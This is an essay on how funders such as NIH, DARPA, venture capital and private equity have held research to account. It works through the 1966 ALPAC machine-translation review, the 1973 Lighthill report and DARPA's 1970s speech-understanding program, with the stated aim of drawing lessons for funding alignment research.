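# How Funders Held AI Research to Account, and What It Implies for Funding Alignment Work

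## How funders hold research to account, and what would count as success

Research on artificial intelligence (AI) has depended on outside money from the start. In 1955 John McCarthy, then a mathematician at Dartmouth, and three colleagues asked the Rockefeller Foundation to fund a summer study of whether a machine could simulate intelligence. According to the National Research Council's *Developments in Artificial Intelligence* (1999), the foundation's officers had doubts but gave $7,500. From the 1960s the US Defense Department paid for most American work in the field, and venture investors, large companies and charitable donors have since helped fund the field too.

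Research funders can't know at the outset which ideas will work, and the first people to find out are researchers whose salaries depend on the funding. Those researchers may have good reasons to keep bad news to themselves. This is an old problem in AI, and it matters a great deal for alignment research, which aims to make AI systems, including very capable ones, pursue what their developers and users intend. If a developer relies on an alignment method that has failed without its knowledge, the damage could go well beyond a wasted grant.

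The rules a funder sets to deal with this make up an accountability structure. To describe one, we can ask who may stop the money, on what evidence, with what consequence for the funded party, and who sees the result. The last question is easy to forget because a funder can review a project carefully and act on the review without ever sharing it with other funders or researchers. The same questions apply to a translation project of the 1950s and to an AI company today, so we can use them to compare the two.

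### Grants, milestones, venture rounds and buyouts

US law distinguishes grants from procurement contracts. *Other Transaction Agreements* (2026), a training course from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA, the US military's agency for high-risk research), defines a grant as support for a public purpose without substantial government involvement in the work. A procurement contract buys something for the government's own use.

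The best-documented grants come from medicine. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) has outside scientists score each proposal, and funded projects run for four or five years. Until 2025 NIH usually committed the money one year at a time, and each renewal depended on "satisfactory progress", available funds and the government's interests. These terms allowed NIH to stop a failing project every year, but it almost never did. The Congressional Research Service's *NIH Grants Policy Under the Second Trump Administration* (2026), citing a dissent by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, reports that NIH ended fewer than six grants midstream between 2012 and January 2025. The agency made more than 64,000 awards in each of the last two full fiscal years of that period.

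That restraint ended abruptly. By April 10, 2026, the health department had terminated 1,392 NIH grants with $539 million still unspent, though it later reinstated many of the grants it had ended or paused. Across the government, the administration often justified terminations by saying that grants did not match its policies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *May 2026 Proposed Rule on Uniform Guidance for Federal Grants* (2026). The current rule, the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 200.340 Termination*, lets an agency end a grant when the recipient breaks its terms, when both sides agree, or, where the law and the grant's terms allow, when the award "no longer effectuates the program goals or agency priorities". None of these grounds directly concerns whether the idea worked. The 2026 proposal would let an agency end a grant whenever it judges termination to be in its own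 interest. Congress has blocked that change through December 11, 2026, according to Nonprofit Brief's *The Grant Rule Freeze Is Now Law* (2026).

So admitting failure has usually posed little risk to a researcher's current grant, but it could hurt their chances of getting the next one. NIH funded 13% of applications for research project grants in fiscal 2025, down from 19% the year before. With odds that low, researchers have an obvious motive to describe a disappointing result as promising.

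A research contract with milestones involves the funder much more closely in the work. A milestone is a result promised by a stated date, which the funder uses to decide whether to keep paying. At DARPA, a program manager chooses projects, follows them closely and can change or end them. Cheney and Van Atta, in *DARPA's Process for Creating New Programs*, note that these managers serve for only three to five years, and that before a program starts, its manager should be able to name the mid-term and final "exams" that will check for success.

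Under DARPA's template for one such agreement, *Other Transaction for Prototypes*, the team receives a fixed sum for each milestone once a designated official verifies it in writing. (An "other transaction" is legally neither a grant nor a procurement contract, and the parties negotiate most of its terms.) The government may end the agreement by written notice after consulting the team, without having to show that anything has gone wrong.

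DARPA's training course tells officials that a "successful" milestone does not require the technology to succeed. A team that did all the work to prepare for a test should still be paid if the test fails. The course's sample budget spreads $110 million of government money over thirteen milestones in three years. The twelfth, worth about $12.2 million, requires the team to finish testing its prototypes and capture the data, but not to reach a particular score. The team can therefore report a bad result honestly without losing that payment, though it may well lose later funding. Only about $19 million is due by the main design review at month twelve, so stopping then would save more than four fifths of the money, minus any commitments the team could not cancel.

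The template's weak point is publication, because the team may not publish without DARPA's approval. The team owes a final report even if the government ends the work, but the report goes to DARPA and to the Defense Technical Information Center, the military's archive of technical reports. There can therefore be a full and candid account of a failure that no outside researcher can read. These terms are also modern. Congress gave DARPA its authority for other transactions in 1989, and the agency's early AI money came with far looser conditions. The National Research Council describes a computing project at MIT in the 1960s that spent about a third of its $2.3 million annual budget on AI "with few specific objectives".

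Venture capital is investment in young companies in return for shares, usually paid in successive rounds from a fund with a fixed life. In Stanford eCorner's *Venture Capital is Gated Capital* (2021), a partner at the investment firm Bessemer Venture Partners describes each round as a gate at which founders get enough money to reach the next one, usually a year or two later, when investors decide again. Investors don't need a right to terminate, since they can decline to pay for the next round. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2015) point out in *Financing Entrepreneurial Experimentation* that investors usually negotiate stronger powers anyway, including the right to fire the managers.

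Venture investors look at whatever predicts a large return, which may be a technical result, early customers, or the interest of other investors. They are not very good at predicting returns. Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2014), in *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation*, found a correlation of only 0.1 between the scores that partners at one successful venture firm gave companies when they first invested and the eventual returns. Across US startups that raised their first early-stage round between 1985 and 2009, about 55% ended at a loss, while the 6% that returned more than five times the investment produced about half of all gross returns. An investor with a portfolio can absorb most failures, and no one involved owes the public an explanation. But a founder who admits a failure may lose the company, the salary and the value of the shares all at once, and Kerr and colleagues add that a stigma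 of failure may deter people from running worthwhile tests at all.

A private-equity fund comes in later, buying control of an established company or division, usually to improve it and resell it. The fund appoints the board and can close a research group through the board and the budget. It will judge the group mainly by what the group adds to earnings and to the resale price. A researcher who admits failure may get the group closed, and an owner who admits it may get less for the business, so both have reason to stay quiet. Because the purchase tends to come after much of the research money has been spent, private equity is poorly suited to stopping a bad idea early.

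### Three outcomes that can come apart

An honest negative result is a public account of how an approach fell short of what was hoped, with enough detail for others to use. Neither a press release announcing that a program has "concluded" nor a frank report in a closed archive meets that standard.

Early termination means ending a failing approach before its planned money is spent, because of evidence about the approach. An agency that cancels a grant because its priorities changed saves money but has not detected a failure, so the NIH terminations since 2025 do not count where policy was the reason. The opposite of early termination is escalation of commitment, where a funder continues a failing project because of what it has already invested.

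A wrongful stop is the ending of an approach that would have worked if continued. It need not involve a mistake about the science. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf show how a venture can pass its first test and still die because capital has become scarce by the time it needs the next round. Wrongful stops are very hard to count, since they usually come to light only when somebody else carries the idea through. Bessemer keeps a public list of famous companies it turned down, Google among them, and it can do so only because other investors said yes. (Those were refusals to begin, which are easier to spot than projects that a funder began and then dropped.)

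A funder can do well on one of these criteria and badly on another. It may stop a failing project promptly but publish nothing, which saves its own money but leaves the next funder to pay for the same discovery. Or the researchers may publish a clear account of the failure while the funder keeps paying for the same approach. A funder that stops nearly every project early will end most of the sound ones along with the failing ones, so the number of projects it has stopped is poor evidence of its judgment.

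### What a truthful report is worth

In staged funding, the funder pays in parts and decides before each new part whether to continue. Some arithmetic shows why this appeals to funders and how much it depends on honesty. Suppose a project costs 10 and has a 0.1 probability of returning 60. The funder can first spend 2 on a test that reveals whether the project will work, then spend the other 8 only if the project passes.

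| Arrangement | Expected value per project |
|---|---|
| Pay the whole 10 at the start | 0.1 × 60 − 10 = −4 |
| Pay 2 for the test, then 8 only on a pass, with truthful reports | 0.1 × (60 − 8) − 2 = +3.2 |
| The same, but half of the failing teams report a pass | 3.2 − 0.9 × 0.5 × 8 = −0.4 |

If ten of a hundred such projects will work, testing all hundred costs 200, finishing the ten good ones costs 80, and those ten return 600, for a net gain of 320. If half of the ninety failing teams report a pass, the funder also pays to finish 45 more projects at 8 each. That adds 360 in costs and turns the gain into a loss of 40.

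Staging still loses less than paying for everything at once, but the projects are no longer worth starting. They break even when about 44% of failing teams report a pass. If all of them do, the value falls back to −4 and the option to stop is worth nothing.

The funder at the gate would not notice anything wrong, either. When half of the failing teams report a pass, 55 projects out of a hundred report one, and ten of those passes are real. Each of the 55 therefore has about an 18% chance of paying 60, an expected return of nearly 11, and continuing it costs another 8. Given what the funder knows, continuing is the right decision every time, even though the scheme as a whole loses money.

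A funder loses more by stopping a sound project (60 − 8 = 52) than by continuing a failing one (8). If the test failed half of the sound projects and every team reported truthfully, the value would drop from 3.2 to 0.6. On these numbers, a funder should accept six needless continuations to avoid one wrongful stop. That ratio depends on the size of the prize, which nobody knows for much research.

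Kerr and colleagues use a similar example with a less decisive test. A project costs $110 and has a 1% chance of being worth $10,000, so paying for it outright loses $10 on average. A test that picks out the one project in ten with a 10% chance of success is worth up to $89, even though most of the projects that pass will still fail. Real tests in research look more like this one. They also point out that somebody has to document the result and pass it to a person who can act on it. Investors do not always want to act: Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf mention the wish to seem friendly to entrepreneurs, and the attachment of people inside a firm to pet projects. (Economists have modelled and measured such stopping decisions in much more detail.)

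A funder can reduce false passes by making failure easier to admit, as DARPA does when it pays for a properly prepared test whatever the outcome, or by having someone outside the team score the test. The arithmetic also covers only the funder and the team. If the funder publishes a failed test, a second funder considering the same idea can keep its 2.

### How far the cases can settle anything

Only a few cases are well documented, and they are not a random sample. Cheney and Van Atta acknowledge that in their work on DARPA they chose programs on which information was easy to get, and that DARPA, like most organizations, publicizes its successes more than its failures. The programs one would want to count, those that funders stopped quietly with no published account, leave the least evidence.

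The surviving records need to be read with care, because accounts of why a funder stopped a project were often written to defend the decision. Alex Roland and Philip Shiman wrote the standard history of Strategic Computing, DARPA's large AI and computing program of 1983 to 1993, with rare access to the agency's internal files. In *ARPA and SCI*, a review of that history, Gwern relates that the two historians never gained complete access and that DARPA eventually cancelled their book contract. When they asked interviewees to name one document from the program that could be taken at face value, nobody could. The National Research Council acknowledges that its own history of AI funding drew little on funders' records.

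Even with perfect records, the verdict on a research program can depend on when it is judged and what the funder wanted at the time. The research institute SRI began building a robot called Shakey with defense money in 1966, and the project's work on planning and machine vision has lasted. The program was still heavily criticized because the funder's expectations had changed.

The effects of a funder's rules are hardest to separate from the effects of the technology available at the time. Gwern argues that the failures in Strategic Computing had little to do with its managers, because the methods did not work or needed computing power that did not yet exist. If that is right, better accountability might have saved money and produced clearer reports, but it would not have made the machines work. The limits of the technology also make it hard to judge whether a funder was wrong to stop a project.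 If an approach was dropped in the 1980s and succeeded thirty years later on vastly faster computers, the idea may have been sound, but another three years of funding would not necessarily have rescued it. Government agencies, venture funds and private-equity owners also backed different kinds of work, in different decades and at different stages of development, and any of these may explain why two funders got different results.

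## Outside reviews that ended programs: machine translation in 1966 and British AI in 1973

On January 7, 1954, Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a computer that turned Russian sentences into readable English, such as "They obtain dynamite from nitroglycerine." The sentences came from a small, restricted set. Over the next decade, the Defense Department, the National Science Foundation and the Central Intelligence Agency paid for machine translation projects, mostly because they hoped to read Soviet science quickly and cheaply.

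By 1963 the three agencies had formed a joint group to coordinate this work, and the group wanted independent technical advice. At the agencies' request, the National Academy of Sciences set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), which first met in April 1964 under John Pierce of Bell Laboratories. Its members included linguists, a psychologist and an AI researcher. Hutchins (1996), a historian of the field, writes in his assessment, *ALPAC*, that two other members had worked on machine translation but had lost faith in its progress.

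In an outside review like this one, the funder keeps the power to end funding but relies on outsiders to judge whether it should. The researchers under review can give evidence but have no vote. The funder decides who else sees the result, and in this case anyone could buy the report for $4.

### What Pierce's committee measured

In the National Academy of Sciences' *Language and Machines* (1966), the committee first named two possible reasons for an agency to fund such research. Either the science was interesting and relevant to the agency, or the work clearly promised to save money or meet an operational need. The committee decided that the agencies had funded the work mostly for the second reason, and judged it by that standard.

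The committee found little unmet need for translators. The employment service in Washington had about 500 translators looking for work and no requests for full-time translators. The Joint Publications Research Service, a government office that sent texts to specialists working part-time at home, had 4,000 translators under contract and used about 300 a month. Forty-five information offices had earlier told Congress that a lack of translators limited their work, so the committee wrote to them. Of the 25 that answered, nine clearly repeated the complaint, and seven of those blamed a shortage of authorized posts.

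To measure translation quality, the psychologist John Carroll took six English translations of passages from a Russian book, three by people and three by computers. He recruited 18 Harvard undergraduates who knew no Russian and 18 English speakers who read scientific Russian well. Each person rated 144 sentences without knowing which translation they came from, and nobody saw two versions of the same sentence. On the nine-point scale for intelligibility, 9 meant a sentence read like ordinary text, and 5 meant its general idea became clear only after considerable study.

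Carroll measured fidelity indirectly. Raters gathered what meaning they could from the translation, then read the original (or a careful English version, if they did not read Russian) and scored how much it added to their understanding. A higher score meant a less faithful translation.

The undergraduates gave the human translations average intelligibility scores of 8.30, 8.21 and 7.36, and the machine translations 5.72, 5.50 and 4.73. The fidelity scores followed nearly the same pattern. Some machine sentences scored higher than some human ones, but readers took about twice as long to read the machine output. The committee also printed samples from four systems, one of which rendered "guinea pigs" as "maritime piglets".

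The National Academy of Sciences report compares the costs of several ways to translate 11 million Russian words a year. The committee offered these estimates "with diffidence", and they leave out the time readers spend.

| Method | Estimated yearly cost | Committee's view of quality |
|---|---|---|
| Translators on staff | $440,000 | Good |
| Outside contractors | $350,000 | Fair to good |
| Joint Publications Research Service | $240,000 | Fair |
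| Human translators with computer-made glossaries | $310,000 | Excellent |
| Machine output corrected by editors | $400,000 | Fair |
| Uncorrected machine output | $80,000 or more | Unsatisfactory |

Uncorrected output was so cheap that it might still have been worth using. To find out, the committee set the saving against the extra time it cost readers:

S = H − M − W × N × (t₂ − t₁)

Human translation cost $21.60 per thousand Russian words and machine translation cost $7.63, a saving of $13.97. But a reader needed 0.16 hours for a thousand words of machine output, compared with 0.08 hours for human translation. With readers' time valued at $10 an hour, the extra reading time cost 80 cents per reader, so with 18 or more readers, machine translation cost more overall. One agency routinely distributed 175 copies of a translation. With that many readers, machine translation would cost about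 $126 more per thousand words than human translation.

This calculation is weaker than Carroll's experiment. It counts every copy as a reader, although the committee worried elsewhere in the report about translations that nobody reads. It also depends on reading time doubling. The committee also cited a separate test of the Air Force's system, in which readers of raw output were only 21% slower than readers of human translations, though their comprehension was 25 to 29% lower. Using the 21% figure moves the break-even point to between 65 and 85 readers. That is still far below 175, so the answer depends on how many of those copies were read.

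### What the agencies did with the report

The committee concluded that useful machine translation of general scientific text did not exist and was not in immediate prospect. It recommended spending on computational linguistics, the study of language with computers, and on practical improvements to translation, starting with better ways to evaluate it. It wanted scientists to judge the computational linguistics work on scientific merit.

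Before publication, the academy's science policy committee feared that the report, read alone, might end support for computational linguistics as well, so it asked Pierce for a separate statement. Pierce suggested funding the field at $2.5 million to $3 million a year, spread over four or five centers.

Hutchins credits the report with ending substantial US funding of machine translation for about twenty years, and with making the subject almost shameful to work on. But he also shows that the retreat had begun earlier. Projects at the universities of Washington and Michigan had ended in 1962, Georgetown had received no funding after 1963, and Harvard's project ended in 1964. Others outlived the report, at Wayne State University until 1972 and at the University of Texas until 1975. Nelson (1967), reporting for the journal *Science*, found only a small number of US institutions still at work.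 (Pierce made a similar attack on speech recognition in 1969, and federal money for both fields revived in the mid-1980s on terms that answered his criticisms.)

The termination came late, because the agencies had spent a decade and, by the committee's count, some $20 million before anyone gave them a reliable measure of quality. Hutchins thinks US research on machine translation cost nearer $12 million or $13 million, because the larger figure includes computer equipment, unrelated linguistics and the committee's own $59,000 cost.

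Hutchins also objects that the committee compared its four samples unfavorably with the 1954 demonstration, which only had to translate sentences chosen for it, and did not mention that two of the four systems were experimental prototypes. When the committee asked translators to correct machine output, eight found this harder than ordinary translation, eight found it easier and six saw no difference, yet the main text quotes one unhappy translator at length. The committee also considered only the US government's need to read Russian, and ignored what businesses elsewhere might want. Its own appendices contain the information behind most of these criticisms. Hutchins nevertheless agrees that the output was poor and did not justify the money.

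### Lighthill's survey

Britain's review was much smaller. The Science Research Council, the main funder of university science, was receiving more and more applications for AI research. The AI group at Edinburgh, founded by Donald Michie and the longest-established in the country, was pressing for an expensive American computer of the kind most US researchers used. The council's chairman, Brian Flowers, asked James Lighthill to survey the field. Lighthill was a Cambridge applied mathematician famous for his work on fluids, with no background in AI. He worked on the survey for 39 days and charged £491.40 (Agar 2020, *What is science for?*).

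Lighthill's independence is in doubt. Agar found that the council gave the apparently independent report a "preliminary steer", and the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) adds that the council was worried about costs. Communications of the ACM's *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* goes further and describes the commission as a way to justify withdrawing money from Michie's laboratory. Lighthill also believed that the best research stays close to practical problems, a conviction Agar traces through his whole career.

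The council published Lighthill's survey with several replies in *Lighthill Report*, by Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues (1973). Lighthill sorted AI into three categories. Category A was advanced automation, such as reading printed characters or inferring chemical structures. Category C was the use of computers to study the brain and nervous system. Category B was a "bridge" between them, which he identified with "building robots" but which also included chess programs and general problem solvers. He thought A and C had made respectable if disappointing progress. He saw so little progress in B that he doubted AI was a single field, and he expected it to split up over the next 25 years.

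His main technical argument was about the combinatorial explosion. A program with ten options at each step must consider a million sequences to look six steps ahead and a trillion to look twelve. A computer a thousand times faster gains only three more steps. Programs avoided this by using heuristics, which are rules of thumb for ignoring some options. If a heuristic cuts the ten options to two, looking twelve steps ahead means checking only 4,096 sequences.

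Lighthill accepted that heuristics worked but pointed out that people had supplied them. The best chess programs played like good amateurs because their programmers had put human chess knowledge into them, and that knowledge did not carry over to other problems. He therefore saw no prospect in the twentieth century of a general program that could learn and handle a large body of knowledge. He also called machine translation the field's most notorious disappointment, citing the American review, which he described as careful.

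### The replies, and what happened to the money

Michie objected that Lighthill had not asked the leading American researchers for their opinions. Lighthill named them in his acknowledgments because he had read their work. Michie also thought that calling the middle category "building robots" mistook the equipment for the subject, like describing aerodynamics as building wind tunnels. He thought a theory of intelligent systems joined categories A and C, and that robots were one way to test it. Michie's group wanted the computer, so he had a good deal at stake, but this criticism does not depend on his interests.

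John McCarthy, by then at Stanford, made much the same point in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*. He argued that the three categories left out AI's main scientific aim, which was to study the structure of information and problem solving, regardless of who or what does the solving. He added that researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning, and that heuristics were their response to it.

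That answers the charge of ignorance better than the argument. Lighthill's harder question was whether a program could ever find its own heuristics. Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex who defended category B as basic research, conceded that nobody had a solution in sight. McCarthy acknowledged other faults in the field. He wrote that too many papers reported that a computer had done something new without explaining how the program worked, so nobody could learn from its mistakes.

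In Britain the survey caused a "massive loss of confidence" in AI that lasted almost a decade, according to an overview accompanying the volume by Lighthill and colleagues. Research continued, but the next attempt at a major program began only in 1982. That year Roger Needham, who had largely agreed with Lighthill in 1973, co-wrote a review that recommended a significant upgrade of Edinburgh's staff and facilities. But in a letter that year, which Agar quotes, Lighthill wrote that his report had helped AI at Edinburgh to flourish while Michie "moved to the sidelines".

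The effect on American funding is much less certain. Communications of the ACM points to another cause. In 1973 Congress, worried about military influence on universities, barred the Defense Department's research agency from funding work without direct military relevance. The restriction hurt the few laboratories that had relied on loosely supervised defense money. The wider field kept growing, and membership of the main American AI interest group rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 by mid-1978.

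### Whether either review stopped sound work

The American review is far stronger as evidence. It describes its methods, prints samples and includes enough data that Hutchins could correct it thirty years later. Lighthill named about fifty people whose work or comments he had used but cited almost no specific papers, so his critics could dispute his categories but had few measurements to check. The difference is partly due to the subject, since translation has customers, a price and human competitors, whereas nobody had agreed on how to measure progress toward general intelligence. A single opinion could also do more damage in Britain, where one source dominated the funding of university research.

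Machine translation eventually worked. Around 1990, IBM researchers got promising results from programs that learned statistically from large collections of human-translated text, and their successors are now in everyday use. On one view, this means the work should not have been stopped in 1966. Victor Yngve, who led MIT's project, told the committee he was convinced that fully automatic translation would one day be feasible. Work continued in Europe and Japan, and Hutchins argues that the United States fell behind. The older approach also proved useful. One of the four systems the committee sampled was probably a forerunner of Systran, which ran on hand-written rules and found users for decades. The committee's definition of machine translation excluded anything that needed a human editor, which made such uses easy to overlook.

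The other view is that the approach the agencies stopped funding was different from the one that later succeeded. They had been paying for hand-built dictionaries and grammars in the hope of early practical use. Statistical translation needed huge quantities of translated text in electronic form and far more computing power than anyone had in 1966. Yngve agreed that current systems were useless without editing, and said nobody could predict how soon researchers would gain the knowledge they lacked. The committee also wanted the underlying research to continue.

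The second view is more convincing about the decision to stop paying for near-term translation systems. It does not justify twenty years of neglect, which went well beyond what the committee had recommended. The committee might have prevented some of that neglect by naming a result that should make the agencies reconsider, but its recommendations include no such result.

Lighthill's forecast also held up for the period he intended. No general system of the kind he doubted appeared before 2000, and McCarthy lost a £250 bet that a computer would reach master-level chess by 1978. Programs did later learn their own heuristics. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero, given only the rules of chess, learned the game by playing against itself, using computing power that no laboratory of the 1970s could have bought. Continued funding in 1973 would not have produced AlphaZero, but it might have kept more trained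 people in Britain. Sutherland worried about losing them because he expected applied work to suffer if basic research lost its support.

Readers cannot judge from the published survey whether the council was wrong to stop any particular British project. Lighthill removed all his specific comments on British research before publication, so they cannot tell which projects he thought had failed, or why.

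## Speech recognition at DARPA: a disputed target, then shared tests

Machine translation had gone a decade without a reliable measure of quality, but when DARPA began a speech program in 1971, it wrote down its targets at the start. One of the competing systems met them five years later, but DARPA still ended the program.

Lawrence Roberts, who directed DARPA's computing office, wanted a machine that could follow connected speech, in which the speaker does not pause between words. According to the National Research Council, he went ahead against the advice of a National Academy of Sciences committee under John Pierce, who had also chaired the review of machine translation. Roberts asked for a vocabulary of 10,000 English words, spoken by anyone. His advisers, including the AI researcher Allen Newell, recommended 1,000 words, a limited number of speakers, a quiet room and a restricted subject.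 DARPA adopted the smaller figure. Roberts committed $3 million a year for five years and intended to fund five more.

The main contracts in this program, Speech Understanding Research, went to Carnegie Mellon University, SRI, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, the System Development Corporation (SDC) and the research company Bolt Beranek and Newman (BBN).

### What the targets left open

Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues, in *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System*, reproduce the targets that the advisers set. By 1976 a system should:

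- accept connected speech from many cooperative speakers of General American English, in a quiet room and through a good microphone, with slight tuning for each speaker
- handle 1,000 words, with "a highly artificial syntax and highly constrained task"
- make semantic errors on less than 10% of sentences
- take no more than a few times as long as the speech itself, on a computer running 100 million instructions a second

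The advisers gave all this only "a moderate chance of success".

A semantic error meant that the system got the speaker's request wrong. In one of the Carnegie Mellon tasks, speakers searched a collection of documents with questions such as "Are any by Feigenbaum and Feldman?" A sentence counted as understood if the system sent the right query to the database, even if it had misheard a small word. In late 1976 Hearsay-II, one of the two main Carnegie Mellon systems, got at least one word wrong in 19% of its test sentences but misunderstood only 9%.

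The targets set a vocabulary size and an error limit that anyone could check, but "many" speakers and "slight" tuning were too vague to check in the same way. The largest gap concerned the grammar. Speech recognition is much easier when a system accepts only a few sentence patterns than when it accepts most of English, even with the same 1,000-word vocabulary. Researchers describe this difference with a branching factor, roughly the number of words the grammar allows at each point in a sentence. The targets called for a highly constrained task but gave no branching factor, so each team could choose its own.

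### How Harpy recognized a sentence

The system that met the targets was Harpy, also from Carnegie Mellon. Raj Reddy, who led the speech work there, explains in *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding* that his group deliberately built a series of "throw-away" systems instead of designing a single one with great care. Hearsay-I, demonstrated in 1972, used separate modules for sounds, grammar and meaning, and got 69% of sentences wrong on average across a range of tasks. Dragon, from 1974, combined all its knowledge in one network and searched every path through it. It got 51% wrong on average but ran five to ten times more slowly. Harpy kept the network but searched only part of it.

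Most of Harpy's work happened before anyone spoke. The developers started with a grammar that specified which sentences the system would accept. Erman and colleagues give a tiny example grammar that allows six sentences, all beginning with "please". The speaker can say "please help" followed by "me" or "us", or "please show" followed by "me" or "us" and then "everything" or "something". A program turned Harpy's grammar into a network of words in which each route from start to finish was a permitted sentence.

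The program then replaced each word with a smaller network of its sounds, including alternative pronunciations. It also applied rules for how sounds change where two words meet. For the 1,011-word document-search task, the finished network had 15,000 points and took 13 hours of computing to build.

When someone spoke, Harpy divided the recording into short segments and labeled each with the speech sounds it resembled. It then worked through the segments from left to right, as follows:

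1. Take every path through the network that is still in play, and extend it to each sound that could come next.
2. Score how well that sound matches the current segment, and add this to the path's total.
3. Find the best total, and discard every path that falls more than a set margin below it.
4. Move to the next segment and repeat. At the end, choose the complete path with the best total.

Suppose the best path has 80 points and the margin is 15. Harpy keeps a path with 70 points and drops one with 60. Only a few paths survive when the speech is clear, but unclear speech gives many paths similar totals, so Harpy keeps them all and slows down. This method, now called beam search, typically examined only about 3% of the network.

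This method can discard the correct sentence if it begins with a badly pronounced word, because the sentence then falls outside the margin. Harpy had done so much of its work in advance that it could use a wide margin. Erman and colleagues, who had built the rival Hearsay-II, thought this was one of three main reasons Harpy beat their system. The others were better rules for the joins between words and much more testing and tuning. They had assembled Hearsay-II's final set of components only in August 1976, a month before the project officially ended.

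Harpy's restricted grammar also contributed a great deal to its accuracy. Sentences in the Hearsay-II test averaged seven words. If any of 1,011 words could appear in any position, there would be about 10²¹ possible seven-word sequences. Harpy's grammar had a branching factor of 33, which cuts the number to about 33⁷, or 43 billion. BBN's system had a branching factor of 196, which allows about 11 quadrillion sequences, roughly 260,000 times as many. These figures are rough because a branching factor is an average. With fewer permitted sentences, fewer sound alike, so Harpy could misidentify several sounds and still find the right sentence.

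But Harpy could not recognize any sentence outside its grammar, however clearly the speaker said it. An industry analyst quoted in Language Industry Monitor's *ARPA's Deep Pockets* (1993) described the program's most successful system as having virtually no linguistic capabilities.

### The scores of 1976

The results that Erman and colleagues reprint from a later review of the program show how differently the teams had tested their systems.

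| System | Test sentences | Speakers | Branching factor | Semantic errors | Million instructions per second of speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Not stated | "Many" | Not stated | Under 10% | About 300 |
| Harpy (Carnegie Mellon) | 184 | 5 | 33 | 5% | 28 |
| Hearsay-II (Carnegie Mellon) | 22 | 1 | 33 and 46 | 9% and 26% | 85 |
| HWIM (BBN) | 124 | 3 | 196 | 56% | 500 |
| SDC | 54 | 1 | 105 | 76% | 92 |

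HWIM, short for "Hear What I Mean", answered questions about travel, including "How much is left in the speech understanding budget?" SRI has no row because it only simulated the part of its system that recognizes words and never ran the system on real speech with a large vocabulary. The National Research Council writes that nobody tested the system SRI and SDC developed together, so the SDC score presumably belongs to a version SDC completed alone.

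Harpy used less than a tenth of the computing the targets allowed and made half the permitted errors. Reddy called the program one of the few cases in AI where a five-year prediction came true on time and within budget. Harpy's results fit that description, although the targets called for "many" speakers and Harpy's five were arguably too few.

The table cannot show which team had the best methods, because only the two Carnegie Mellon systems, Harpy and Hearsay-II, ran the same task on the same test data. HWIM and SDC used much looser grammars and had no training sentences from each speaker, while the Carnegie Mellon systems had about 20. The grammar seems to have mattered a lot, since Hearsay-II's errors rose from 9% to 26% when the branching factor went from 33 to 46.

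Hearsay-II's 9% error rate is also very weak evidence. It corresponds to two mistakes in 22 sentences, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 29%. Reddy reports about 16% for the same grammar on roughly a hundred sentences from the training data. Hearsay-II therefore passed or failed depending on which sentences one counted, though the two figures may come from slightly different versions of the system.

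Harpy's accuracy also depended on the conditions. On strings of spoken digits, it got 2% of words wrong when it had sound patterns for each speaker and 7% when it used one set of patterns for 20 speakers. Over the telephone, it got up to 11% wrong.

### Why DARPA did not pay for the second five years

The National Research Council traces the dispute to the program's start, when nobody had fully worked out how to test the systems. After Harpy's results came in, researchers and DARPA officials argued about how the developers had run the tests, and some DARPA managers concluded that the program had missed its objectives. DARPA then ended the program without funding the planned continuation.

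The advisers had written down what a system should achieve, but not who would choose the test sentences or how hard the grammar had to be. If a manager thought the grammar too easy or the speakers too few, Reddy's group had no earlier agreement to appeal to. The lack of an agreed test does not mean that Harpy's score was wrong.

J. C. R. Licklider, who had served on the advisory board, remembered another reason. He thought the program had met its main objectives but lacked "a conspicuously good demonstrable device", and that people felt it was too early to push for a working system. If he was right, a better test would not have saved the program. DARPA had also originally wanted a 10,000-word vocabulary. Harpy's network grew very large as the task became more complex, and Reddy acknowledged that the design did not extend easily to vocabularies of that size, though he expected to overcome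 this. The AI researcher Mark Stefik offers a third view, that the case shows the danger of "prematurely imposing short-term goals and milestones" on a young field.

The program left a good public record of its failures. The teams published their scores, including error rates of 56% and 76%, along with descriptions of how each system worked. Marvin Denicoff of the Office of Naval Research thought the work was worth recording, and he then persuaded DARPA to pay for a study that the original plan had not required. It called for visits to every site and a record of what had succeeded, what had failed and what remained unresolved. Its reports appeared in 1979 and 1980.

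It is harder to say whether DARPA was right to end the program. Ending it saved the money intended for a second five years, and several of the systems had performed badly. But the program also included the idea that later succeeded. James Baker had built his Dragon system with hidden Markov models, which estimate the probability that a sequence of words would produce the recorded sounds. He used statistics, while most of his colleagues tried to program in knowledge of language.

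The statistical approach survived because others paid for it. James and Janet Baker moved to IBM in 1975, where a research group was already taking a similar approach. Their IBM program recognized 1,000 words but needed about an hour to decode one sentence. They left for a subsidiary of the oil company Exxon, which gave up on speech recognition within three years. In 1982 they founded Dragon Systems. DARPA gave the company a contract in 1986, and in 1997 Dragon released a dictation program for continuous speech with a 23,000-word vocabulary.

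DARPA withdrew from an approach that eventually worked. But a computer took an hour to process each sentence, so five more years of funding would probably not have produced a usable product. DARPA's withdrawal would have done far more damage if IBM had stopped too.

### Pierce's complaint and Wayne's answer

Pierce had predicted trouble before the program began. In 1969, while an executive at Bell Laboratories, he published a letter in the *Journal of the Acoustical Society of America* titled "Whither Speech Recognition?" His technical argument was that people often understand speech in a noisy place by guessing from context, so a machine that could transcribe anything would need a native speaker's intelligence and knowledge of the language.

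Pierce also attacked how researchers worked, comparing most of them to "mad inventors or untrustworthy engineers". He wrote that a typical researcher built an elaborate, expensive system that did very little or failed for obscure reasons, and that nobody learned anything definite from it: "The work has been an experience, not an experiment." He thought the glamour of the subject misled researchers as much as it did their funders.

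Furui (2015) writes in *Whither Speech Recognition?* that Pierce's view halted speech recognition research at Bell Laboratories. It resumed several years later under Fumitada Itakura, a visiting researcher from the Japanese telephone company NTT. Cieri, Liberman and colleagues (2022) say in *Reflections on 30 Years of Language Resource Development and Sharing* that the letter damaged funding more widely. It did not stop DARPA, which started its largest speech program to date two years later. DARPA's own ten-year gap began only when that program ended, so the argument over the 1976 tests probably contributed at least as much as the letter did.

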